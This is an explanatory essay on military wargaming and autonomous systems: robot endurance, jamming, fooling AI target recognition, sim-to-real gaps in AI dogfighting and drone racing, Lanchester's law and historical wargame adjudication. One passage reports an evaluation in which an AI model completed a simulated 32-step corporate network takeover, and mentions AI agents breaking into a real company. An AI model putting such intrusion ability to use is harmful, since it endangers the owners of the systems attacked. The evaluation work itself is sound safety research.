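The robot could last two days between services largely because it spent much of its time standing still. A small attack drone uses most of its power to stay in the air. A battery that can run a drone's 1,000-watt motors for ten minutes could run a 10-watt camera and radio for almost 17 hours. The Snake Island Institute describes Russian attacks in which larger drones carry small ones and release them 5 to 10 kilometres from the target, partly to save the small drones' batteries. Flying that distance at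 25 metres a second takes three to seven minutes.

The Lowy Institute quotes a Ukrainian soldier whose unit used one Termit robot for 18 supply trips in a month. The robot was on the move for 88.5 hours, which is about five hours a trip and 12% of the month. This may not be its maximum, since the unit may not have needed more trips, but it is probably a better guide to an advancing machine force than 45 days in a static position. Most Ukrainian ground robots carry supplies or evacuate the wounded, and they completed more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

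Ukrainian officials told Washington Technology that they never have enough batteries or ammunition. Units fit larger batteries or supply each robot with two to four batteries, so someone has more to charge and carry forward.

A machine force can take losses that would break a human unit, as long as factories replace the machines. In late October 2026, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 ground robots against Russian lines in a single attack. Axe's *Роботи замість піхоти* calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind, and Axe thinks it failed. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) is more cautious, because the footage and the claim that Russian drones destroyed all 28 robots come from pro-Russian sources, and the Ukrainian command had confirmed nothing by 6 November.

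Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that the country would receive 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026. At that rate, about 137 a day, factories could replace 28 robots in about five hours. But the 25,000 was a target, and factories can be destroyed too. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) reports that a Russian attack destroyed the production facilities of a Ukrainian company developing attack drones for a Pentagon project.

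### Losing the signal

Most of these machines also depend on a link to their operators. An enemy can jam radio and satellite links, and fibre-optic cable catches on trees and breaks, as 24h's *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga* explains. Kirichenko says ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones.

The Pentagon project Albon covered was meant to produce cheap drones that can hit targets despite jamming. In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, tested two of them in Alaska over four days. On the second day, one repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill. The other flew past its target and burst into flames on impact. Both came closer to their targets by the end of the test.

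Trent Emeneker, who leads autonomy projects for the unit, said it was too early to tell how much of the trouble came from jamming and how much from software bugs. Another company in the project had already met its test requirements in Ukraine. The Alaska results therefore don't show that jamming defeats such drones in general, but a designer shouldn't assume that a drone built to resist jamming will do so.

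### Cardboard boxes and striped trucks

A machine that can work without a communications link has to recognise its target by itself, so the enemy can try to deceive it. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts the best-known example, from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA engineers spent six days training a detection system on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

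The system had learned to recognize people walking, so it failed to detect Marines who no longer looked like that. Scharre said that the test did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. The story is also one DARPA official's recollection of a single day, so it explains a type of failure without showing how common it is.

Russian forces appear to be trying something similar. RFE/RL reported in June 2026 that they had painted trucks with bold stripes to confuse the software in Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the software would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern. KataGo's developers had much the same problem with new versions of the ring attack.

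Designers can't solve this just by making the software recognise more things. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy pointed out that a system trained to find military buses shouldn't extend that category to school buses. He and Humphreys based their reasoning on how such software learns, not on counts of trucks hit.

Humphreys said that a person can easily see through the striped disguise on a truck, and a Ukrainian spokesman said that a person always authorises strikes. The stripes may still hide the truck from software that picks out possible targets for the operator. They should work best when jamming has cut off the operator, who would otherwise have recognised the truck.

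Controlled tests give firmer evidence, though they used civilian machines. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) reports that researchers tricked the visual tracking of three leading consumer drones and could draw them close enough to catch with a net gun or make them crash.

### One flaw in every machine

A force with good endurance can still be fragile. If its machines use the same software, sensor or network, one flaw can stop them all at once, no matter how many spares it has.

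*Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that a global outage of the Starlink satellite network during a US Navy test in August 2025 left two dozen drone boats drifting off California for almost an hour. Starlink had also struggled during Navy tests in April, without an outage, because controlling several boats and aerial drones at once used so much data. Adding machines to a force can therefore weaken the connection they all need.

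In May of that year, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at over a dozen. Stopping is a sensible response to a confusing order on a test range, but in battle it would leave the boats stationary and easier to hit.

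The earlier example of a jammer with a one-in-two chance of cutting a vehicle's link shows how a game can hide this danger. With four vehicles, a designer can roll separately for each one or roll once for all of them:

| Rule | Average number of vehicles able to fire | Chance that none can fire |
|---|---|---|
| A separate roll for each vehicle | 2 | 1 in 16 |
| One roll for all four | 2 | 1 in 2 |

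The two forces would look the same in a report that gives only average firepower. The single roll is more realistic if all four vehicles use the same radio and software.

Eight copies of one detector may all miss the same cardboard box. People have shared weaknesses too, since a whole battalion can be exhausted on the same night, but eight tired sentries are unlikely to lose concentration at the same moment. However, one software update can fix every copy of a detector. Ukraine is also trying to fit its robots with several backup links, according to 24h, so that a vehicle can keep going if it loses one.

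### Putting tiredness and breakdowns into a game

Players who go home every evening make Blue perform better than it would in a long battle. Keeping them awake for three days would be realistic but impractical, so designers need a rule for fatigue, such as a growing chance that a tired headquarters overlooks a report. They can't take that chance directly from the laboratory figures, because reactions that are 24% slower don't mean 24% fewer hits or 24% worse orders. A control team could replay the same battle with a mild penalty and a severe one, and distrust the result if the winner changes.

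Machines that never need servicing make Red look better. The two errors might even cancel out in the number of wins, but they would still teach Blue the wrong tactics. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* describes how defenders systematically attack supply vehicles, which are often easier to hit than the troops in contact, and how the attackers then lose momentum. If Red's robots never need batteries or ammunition, Blue's players have no reason to look for the service team behind them.

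Hit rates also change over a longer war. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports Ukrainian data from RUSI research showing that the share of GMLRS guided rockets that hit their targets fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to about 30% in 2023–2024, and often to about 8% in 2025, as Russian defences adapted. The number of rockets needed for one hit therefore rose from about 1.4 to 12.5. A wargame designer who kept the 2022 hit rate would make a stock of rockets last almost nine times too long.

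Weather is just as easy to leave out of a game. Ukrainian soldiers reported that cloud and rain limited their drone flights around Pokrovsk in October and November 2025, which let Russian troops slip through in larger groups. The Institute for the Study of War says the weather contributed to Russia's advances there but did not decide them. A game could draw the weather before each move and ground some of both sides' drones on bad days.

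## When simulated contests were repeated in the real world

Wargame designers can write rules for weather, tiredness and breakdowns, but they can't repeat a war to find out whether the rules were right. Engineers can test simulations of smaller contests by repeating the contests in the real world. Programs that learned to dogfight or race drones in a simulator have since flown real aircraft, sometimes against people. Engineers call the difference between a system's performance in a simulator and in the real world the sim-to-real gap. It is easiest to see in drone racing, because organisers publish the results. Air forces have flown contests that matter more to planners, but they have not published the scores.

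### Five wins in a simulated F-16

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighter jets in dogfights, close-range fights between aircraft that can see each other. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, won with a program called Falco. Falco then beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, as DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports. The pilot, known only by his call sign, Banger, was an instructor with more than 2,000 hours in the jet.

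Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* sets out the rules:

- One jet fought one other jet, with guns and no missiles.
- The "gun" was an invisible cone, 3,000 feet long and one degree wide. A jet did damage by keeping its opponent inside the cone, so the program never had to decide when to fire.
- The program received perfect information about the position and movement of both aircraft.
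- The jets could ignore the training rules that keep real pilots at least 500 feet apart and forbid shots from nearly head-on. Both broke these limits routinely.

Most of these rules suited Falco, whose main strength was precise pointing. A real cannon shell takes about a second to travel 3,000 feet, and a jet can fly 250 metres in that time, so a pilot has to aim well ahead of the target. The cone made this unnecessary. Falco also knew exactly where Banger was, while Banger had to look for Falco through a virtual-reality headset.

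The simulation favoured the human pilot in one respect. Banger's simulated aircraft pulled up to 9 G in the last fight, according to The Next Web, but he felt none of that force because he was on the ground.

Banger thought Falco had exploited his habits. Years of training under the safety rules had made him reluctant to fly very close to another aircraft or shoot at it head-on. Those rules wouldn't apply in a war, so this part of Falco's advantage could carry over to combat, at least against pilots who had only practised under them. Banger said he would like an autonomous aircraft to take such shots for him in combat.

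Heron had trained Falco for about five weeks, on at least 4 billion examples, against a league of 102 other programs with different goals and ways of controlling the jet. The Go researchers later suggested this kind of varied opposition as a defence against hidden weaknesses. When defending, Falco's predecessors went below the minimum altitude in almost half of cases. Heron fixed this obvious weakness before the final, and when Banger took the fifth fight down towards that altitude, Falco stayed above it and won again.

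Falco could not learn during the event, so Banger could keep looking for another weakness, but the five fights lasted only about ten minutes in total. The Go expert who beat KataGo could study many recorded games first. Five fights are also a small sample. A program that won only 55% of its fights would still win five in a row about one time in 20, although these fights were so one-sided that the two sides were probably not that evenly matched.

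Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said that simulation is "doomed to succeed". Only real flights could test his suspicion that Falco might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", an error in the simulator that gave it an advantage no real jet would have.

### The X-62A flights

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has a modified F-16, the X-62A VISTA, which a computer can fly while safety pilots sit in the cockpit. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, making 12 flights between the 1st and the 16th, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). Some programs flew dogfights and others fought at longer range, but all of their opponents were simulated. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reports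 no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he doesn't describe.

The amount of rework gives some idea of how hard it was to move from simulation to real flight. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Breaking Defense reports that engineers sometimes revised the software within a day and sometimes loaded a new version while the jet was in the air. Some of this work may not have been related to the sim-to-real gap, since any new aircraft software needs corrections.

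In the simulator, the programs had not learned the limits that stop a pilot from overstressing the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Without those limits, a program can win with a turn that would damage a real F-16. Engineers added the limits before the live dogfights.

In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks fighting a crewed F-16. It began with defensive flying and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to take over. Hefron would not say how often the AI had won, citing classification. He told Defense News (2024) that the purpose was to show that such programs can be tested safely in air combat.

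Even a published score would not have shown whether Falco's 5–0 win could be repeated in real aircraft. The jets in the live flights came no closer than 2,000 feet, four times the training limit that the simulated jets kept breaking, so the flights left out Falco's closest passes. The flights did show that a program trained mostly in a simulator could fly a real fighter through violent manoeuvres without an emergency, which many pilots would have doubted in 2020.

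Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that until a program flies, "it's all guesswork". According to Fortune (2024), the engineers feed data from each flight back into the simulator, and the program trains on it before flying again. By May 2024, the X-62A had flown only about two dozen more AI dogfights, while Falco had trained on billions of simulated ones.

### Real sensors and longer ranges

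Modern fighters would usually try to shoot each other down with missiles from beyond visual range. At that range, a pilot depends on radar and other sensors, which may show an opponent late, in the wrong place or not at all. A simulation with perfect information would remove most of this difficulty, so a simulated win at long range needs real-world checking even more than one in a dogfight.

In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing tested Helsing's program, Centaur, in a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic. Centaur flew the jet and told the pilot when to fire. Only the third flight was against a real aircraft, a Gripen D with a human pilot, according to Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025). Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* describes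 how the test team varied the starting distance and speed, and sometimes cut off data from the command network.

Helsing (2025) claims "human-level capabilities" for Centaur but gives no score. Saab's chief innovation officer, Marcus Wandt, flew with it and said that a human pilot could no longer be sure of winning. Both companies sell the technology, and Saab owns 5% of Helsing, so the claim should be supported by a published record of wins and losses.

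In the United States, the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts of a live T-38 training jet over eight flights in April 2026. The program found the target with a real infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The real sensor removed one of AlphaDogfight's biggest shortcuts. But an intercept only means getting into a position to attack, and a planner can learn little from the 27 successes without knowing how many attempts failed or how hard the T-38 tried to get away.

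| Test | Opponent | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Computer-generated aircraft | No major problems, some differences from simulation |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Safety pilots never took over, score withheld |
| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | Crewed Gripen D on the third flight | Flew the jet and cued shots, no score |
| X-62A, April 2026 | Live T-38 | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
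| Gripen E with Saab's own program, 2026 | None reported | Flew long-range scenarios, no score |
| Standard F-16 with an autonomy kit, mid-2026 | None reported | AI controlled the jet in flight |

Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* covers the second Gripen programme. The last test in the table matters mainly because it could make many more flights possible. The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, but the US Air Force can fit the new kit to ordinary F-16s without changing their core software. DARPA (2026) plans to use the modified F-16s for long-range combat with several aircraft, and its programme manager said in July that "many hard questions remain" about how AI would cope with the confusion of war. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI was routinely flying mock dogfights by September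 and describes combat beyond visual range as the next step.

Even with real jets, part of a long-range contest will stay simulated, because nobody will fire a live missile at a crewed aircraft in a test. Testers have to use a model to estimate whether each shot would have hit. *USAF's Autonomous AI fighter drone just fired a 'real' AMRAAM air-to-air missile* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an uncrewed American jet fired a real AMRAAM air-to-air missile in 2026, but that was a firing test with no opponent trying to win.

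### Drone races with public results

Swift, a program developed at the University of Zurich, raced small four-rotor drones against three human champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a 75-metre lap through seven square gates, in a space 30 metres long, 30 wide and 8 high. The first drone to complete three laps won. The human pilots had a week to practise, and all the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion.

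| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

If Swift and the champions were evenly matched, Swift would still score at least this well about one time in five, so the races don't prove that it was better. Swift hit its opponent in four of its ten losses and a gate in another four, and was simply slower in the other two. It also set the fastest race time, by half a second.

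Swift took about 40 milliseconds to react to what its sensors detected, while expert pilots took an average of 220. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone travels about one metre in 40 milliseconds and six metres in 220, and the gates on the track were on average about 11 metres apart. Swift also had a motion sensor, while the pilots stood beside the track and could not feel how their drones were moving. The pilots' advantage was that their cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

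The pilots were better at coping with the unexpected. They could crash at full speed and carry on if their drone still worked, but Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash, and a change in the lighting could make it fail. Swift also had no information about its opponent's position. A human with a clear lead could slow down to be safe, while Swift always flew for the fastest expected time.

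The Zurich team had set up the track and the drones itself. In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology won a competition in Abu Dhabi where the organisers supplied the drones and designed the track. TU Delft reports that its drone, which had a single forward-looking camera, first beat 13 other autonomous drones and then won a knockout tournament against human pilots, including three former world champions. If each of those three matches had been a coin toss, the drone would have had a one in eight chance of winning them all. The result is good evidence that a machine could compete with champions outside its developers' laboratory, but weaker evidence that it was better than them.

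A human, world champion MinChan Kim, won the rematch in January 2026 against a drone from the Abu Dhabi team TII Racing. Each had won four races when they started the ninth. Kim was leading when the drone hit a gate and could not recover, according to City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers.

TII Racing had also won the speed test, in which autonomous drones flew alone on a clear track, with a lap of 12.032 seconds. The organisers call this the fastest lap by any competitor but publish no lap time for Kim, so the machine's margin over him is unknown. Delft's team came second with 12.832 seconds, about 7% slower. It won the top race with several autonomous drones on the track at once, so the fastest drone on an empty track may not be the best at racing against others.

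### Why a program can win in a simulator and crash outside

The Delft team first trained a neural network to copy mathematically optimal flying. "When replicated in a simulation, these solutions work perfectly," team member Robin Ferede told the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), where the method originated. The real drone crashed. The team used data from the failed flights to improve its model of the drone, but the model never fully matched the real aircraft.

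Part of a gap like this comes from physics that the simulator leaves out or gets slightly wrong. If a simulated drone flying at 20 metres a second can slow down by 20 metres a second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop before a wall. A program trained to fly as fast as possible will start braking exactly 10 metres away. If the real drone brakes 10% less strongly, it needs 11.1 metres and hits the wall. A cautious pilot who always brakes at 15 metres would still stop in time.

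Sensors also cause trouble, because a simulator has the drone's exact position, while a real drone has to estimate it from blurred pictures and imperfect motion readings. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with older methods that plan a path in advance. The older methods did as well as Swift or better with simplified physics and perfect knowledge of position, but their performance collapsed without those conditions. A simulator can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order, which is worse for a buyer than slightly overrating both.

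Training can also magnify the effect of a small simulator error, because the program searches for whatever scores well, including manoeuvres the simulator overrates. If 1,000 manoeuvres each really work 50% of the time, and a simulator misjudges each one at random, typically by five percentage points, the one that looks best will appear to work about 66% of the time. If the program had tried only ten, the best would appear to work about 58% of the time. Either choice would still work 50% of the time in the air, so the longer search improves the simulated record without improving real performance. Javorsek had this danger in mind with Falco.

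#### Two remedies

Engineers can vary the simulator during training, a method called domain randomisation. In the braking example, they would give the drone a different braking strength in each practice flight, perhaps from 16 to 24 metres per second every second. To stop safely every time, the program would learn to start braking 12.5 metres from the wall. The drone would then survive the 10% error, but it would be slower than one trained on the right value. The Delft team used this approach in *One Net to Rule Them All* to train one network for different racing drones. The method protects only against differences that engineers thought to include, so varying the braking strength would not help a drone whose camera fails in low sun.

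The alternative is to correct the simulator with measurements, as the Zurich team did in four steps:

1. It trained a first version of Swift's control program in an ordinary simulator, with rewards for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view.
2. It flew this version on the real track while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position.
3. It calculated how far the drone's own position estimates and movements differed from what the simulator predicted. The errors in position were partly random, while the errors in movement mostly repeated themselves.
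4. It added both kinds of error to the simulator and continued the training there.

Correcting the simulator took only a little real data, but the corrections were specific to one type of drone, with its own sensors, on one track. Delft had less chance to prepare this way because the organisers controlled the track and the drones. It switched to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and adjusted its network between runs in the final tournament. The X-62A's engineers also relied on making changes between flights.

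Both remedies work much better for a force's own machines than for the enemy's. The US Air Force can measure how an F-16 turns and use the result in its simulator. It can't test a Chinese drone and its software in the same way, so a simulated Red has to be based on estimates. Designers can still vary those estimates widely, as in domain randomisation, and look for a Blue plan that works across the range.

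### A simulated company network

Tests of software that attacks computers are closer to real conditions than simulations of physical combat, because a test network can run the same programs as a real one. The network's designers still have to decide what to leave out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice network in which an intruder has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

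AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. According to The Decoder, a newer version finished in six of ten attempts. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so the newer one may not be better.

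AISI says the test network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that companies often have, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. It concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, but it can't say whether the model could do the same to a well-defended one.

Defenders, who were missing from the test, could have lowered the model's 30% success rate. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting somebody who then shut the intruder out, an intruder would get through all of them unnoticed only about 19% of the time, and the model's success rate would fall to about 6%. With a 1% chance per step, it would fall only to about 22%. The test gives no way to tell which figure is closer to the truth. A model penalized for setting off alarms might also act more carefully and take longer.

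AISI plans to add monitoring and a live response to later tests because networks without defences no longer separate the best models from each other. AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, so at least some of this ability works outside a practice network.

### Which simulated wins have carried over

Fast, precise control of a single machine has carried over best from simulation to the real world. Racing drones kept most of their skill outside the simulator, and learned programs have flown full-sized fighters safely. In these cases the engineers knew the task in advance, and the drones' tracks did not change during a race. The engineers could also test the real machine, correct the software and try again. They would have much less opportunity to prepare this way in a war, because the enemy changes the task and a failed attempt can destroy the aircraft.

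Races also give an opponent few ways to interfere. Swift could ignore the other drone and still win most of its races, so its record provides little evidence of whether opponents could find and exploit a weakness, as they did with KataGo. KataGo had no sim-to-real gap, because a Go board is the same in training and in a match. An autonomous fighter would face both problems. No air force has announced a proper test, which would give skilled pilots weeks of real flights against the same version of a program, reward them for finding a trick that beats it every time, and publish every result.

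Until then, a planner has public evidence that an AI fighter can carry out manoeuvres it learned in a simulator, but none about how often it would beat a good pilot in a real jet. A wargame that used Falco's 5–0 record to set the AI's chance of winning each dogfight would be relying on a contest with perfect information and a simulated gun.

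## How a game decides who wins

When an AI fighter meets a crewed one in a wargame, the control team has to decide which aircraft survives, and the players plan around that decision. Reliable figures rarely exist for weapons that have never been used in combat. Control teams can ask experts to rule on the outcome, roll dice and look up the result in a table, or have a computer calculate each side's losses. Many games combine these methods.

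### Expert rulings

After wargaming became a routine part of Prussian officers' education, the Prussians tried to write rigid rules for calculating outcomes. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, reports that looser methods, which relied on the game director's judgement, became more popular as wargaming spread after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870.

An expert can rule on an engagement without a database if they know how similar engagements went. A submariner, for example, can draw on decades of exercises. But nobody has seen 500 autonomous drones attack a well-defended fleet, so an expert ruling on such an attack has to start from the nearest familiar case, such as a salvo of anti-ship missiles, and guess how the drones would differ.

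Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that the usual methods of adjudication become unreliable on new problems with little experience or data behind them, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict. He thinks one cause is the mistaken belief that adjudicators are impartial controllers, when they are the dominant players. A director's ruling that the drones find the fleet may matter more than anything Blue's admiral ordered. A game's report should therefore list the adjudicators' rulings and reasons as well as the players' orders.

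### Dice and tables

A table gives the chance of each result when one type of weapon attacks another, and a dice roll determines the result. The chances for an old missile can come from test firings and past wars, but those for a new one often come from a model.

In *Are They Channeling Trevor Dupuy?*, the Dupuy Institute, which studies past battles to improve combat models, quotes RAND's explanation of the numbers in one of RAND's board games. According to RAND, the designers scored individual NATO and Russian weapons, from tanks to light machine guns, and added up the scores for each type of unit. They then adjusted the totals for training, supply and other factors. The air units' strengths came from separate models. A board game can therefore depend on computer models as much as a fully digital one, and its players may not realise this.

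Rolling dice repeatedly shows how much luck affects a battle's outcome, but not whether the odds are right. If a table gives a drone a 30% chance of hitting a ship and the real chance is 10%, every game played with that table repeats the error. Similarly, playing more games doesn't correct a language model that misplays Red. A control team that isn't sure of the 30% can prepare a second table with a lower figure and replay the battle.

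### Lanchester's square law

A computer can also calculate losses without dice. One of the oldest methods is Lanchester's square law, named after the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. It assumes that every unit can fire at the enemy throughout the battle.

Let *B* and *R* be the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting. Each Blue unit destroys *b* Red units a minute, and each Red unit destroys *r* Blue units a minute. Blue therefore loses *rR* units a minute, and Red loses *bB*.

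As the two sides shrink, *bB*² and *rR*² fall at the same rate, 2*brBR*, so the difference *bB*² − *rR*² stays constant. If it is positive at the start, Red reaches zero first and Blue wins; if it is negative, Red wins. Because the size of each force is squared, doubling a force helps it as much as making each unit four times as effective.

Suppose Blue has 100 crewed vehicles with an effectiveness of 0.02, and Red has 150 drones with an effectiveness of 0.01. Then *bB*² is 200 and *rR*² is 225, so Red wins. Blue has nothing left after about two hours. At that point 0.01*R*² equals the difference of 25, so Red has 50 drones left.

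Now lower Red's effectiveness to 0.008. *rR*² falls to 180, and Blue wins with about 32 vehicles left. The table shows how the result changes with this one number:

| Red's effectiveness | Winner | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Blue | 66 |
| 0.008 | Blue | 32 |
| 0.0089 | Nearly a draw | Almost none |
| 0.010 | Red | 50 |
| 0.015 | Red | 96 |

Blue wins instead if the effectiveness of Red's drones is below about 0.0089, which is 11% less than the first estimate. Nobody knows the effectiveness of an untested weapon that precisely. Even when a weapon has a long combat record, its effectiveness can change by much more than 11%, as it did for Ukraine's guided rockets. Blue also wins if nine of Red's 150 drones fail to start.

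Designers might know only that Red's effectiveness lies between 0.005 and 0.015. If every value in that range is equally likely, Red wins about 61% of the time. Commanders who were told only that "Red wins with 50 drones left" would not know this.

#### What the law leaves out

The law has no terrain, weather, surprise, jamming or supply. It also has no luck, so the same inputs always give the same result.

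Both sides fight to the last unit, which real armies rarely do. If Blue's crews had withdrawn after losing 30 of their 100 vehicles, Red would have lost 39 drones instead of 100. A designer who assumes that people retreat and drones don't gives Red an advantage unrelated to its weapons.

Manoeuvre can reverse the result. Suppose Blue catches Red's drones in two separate groups of 75. With the original effectiveness figures, Blue has 85 vehicles left after destroying the first group and 66 after destroying the second. But the first fight takes about 42 minutes, so the plan works only if Red can't bring its two groups together in that time.

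Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rules in Ground Combat*, assumes that the square law holds in small areas of a battlefield and asks whether a similar law holds for the whole. The answer depends on how the time needed for information, decisions and movement compares with the length of the battle. A machine that plans faster could therefore change both the equation a designer should use and the numbers that go into it.

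Lanchester's law may not describe real battles well. According to the Dupuy Institute, the political scientist Stephen Biddle believes nobody has found empirical support for it, or for the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. The law is still useful for finding which assumption decides a game, because anyone can check the arithmetic in a few minutes.

### The games before Midway

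Control teams sometimes overrule their own dice. The best-known case comes from the Japanese navy's preparations for the Battle of Midway, in which it lost four aircraft carriers in June 1942. Admiral Yamamoto hosted a first round of games aboard the battleship *Yamato* from 1 to 4 May. In one game, bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and the umpire's dice gave nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who ran the games, reduced the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* still sank, but it returned in the next game, an invasion of New Caledonia and Fiji.

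Ugaki had a good reason for his ruling, though many authors tell this as a story about arrogance. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) points out that in the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers from high altitude and hit nothing. Dive bombers did the damage. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Rubel also thinks the umpires were right to correct a very unlikely roll.

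Umpires can go too far in correcting unlikely rolls. In a game with 50 rolls, a one-in-36 result has about a three-in-four chance of turning up at least once. An umpire who cancels every such result removes the bad luck that a real commander should expect.

More seriously, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, two naval officers who wrote a book about the battle after the war, claimed that Ugaki also changed the results of air combat and that his changes always favoured Japan. The museum treats Fuchida as the only eyewitness and lists several things he got wrong elsewhere, including a false claim to have attended the Japanese surrender. But *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on a naval wargaming blog, quotes a passage that identifies Okumiya as the umpire who threw the dice. The story therefore has two witnesses, but no records of the games survive, and the two men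 wrote their book together and may have wanted to shift blame onto Ugaki.

Another part of the legend has weaker evidence. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* says that the officer playing the Americans did what Admiral Nimitz later did, and that the umpire ruled it "impossible". The blog traces a story of this kind to a 1946 pamphlet by a former Japanese officer, who heard it second-hand and didn't say when it happened.

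The Japanese played another round, which ended on 25 May, two days before the carriers sailed. According to the blog, the American carriers came out to fight, and Japan sank both but lost one carrier and had two damaged. There is no sign that anyone overruled the result. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway* (2009) adds that this round revealed a gap in the Japanese air search.

Accounts differ on how the planners responded to these warnings. Rubel says that somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese ones, but that the planners ignored the question because their plan depended on surprise, and didn't add more searches. According to the blog, Vice Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, was ordered to keep half his torpedo bombers armed against ships, though the precaution failed in the battle.

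Ugaki could have accepted that high-level bombers would miss and still continued the game with two carriers sunk. The dice roll overstated the bombers' accuracy, but it produced a situation that the Japanese needed to think about.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In Millennium Challenge 2002, the control team returned most of a fleet to play. US Joint Forces Command ran the experiment in July and August 2002, with more than 13,500 people and a mix of live and simulated forces. Its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* says the purpose was to assess a concept called Rapid Decisive Operations. The scenario was set in 2007, and Red was a rogue military commander in the Gulf, played by retired Marine general Paul Van Riper.

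Blue sent Red an ultimatum and moved ships into the Gulf, so Red's commander, Van Riper, attacked first with aircraft, ships and missiles. He had sent his most sensitive orders by courier to keep them off the radio. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed the damage and concluded that Blue had lost major warships and four amphibious ships. The control team ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships.

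Van Riper (2002) says in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that the control team based its figure on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. The report, partly declassified by the US government in 2024, also describes a real fault in the simulation that had prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval expert therefore removed every hit by those missiles, but this saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

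Van Riper lists small boats among the assets that had "minimal effects", although popular accounts often credit swarms of them with Red's success. This makes the game a poor precedent for attacks by drone boats.

#### How the control team constrained Red

Van Riper complains of many restrictions after the attack as well as before it:

- Red could not begin major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because there weren't enough staff to run the game around the clock.
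- From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders for Red's forces to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper.
- The controllers had Red's air-defence radars switched on so that Blue could attack them. If Blue failed to destroy them, the controllers planned to turn them off.
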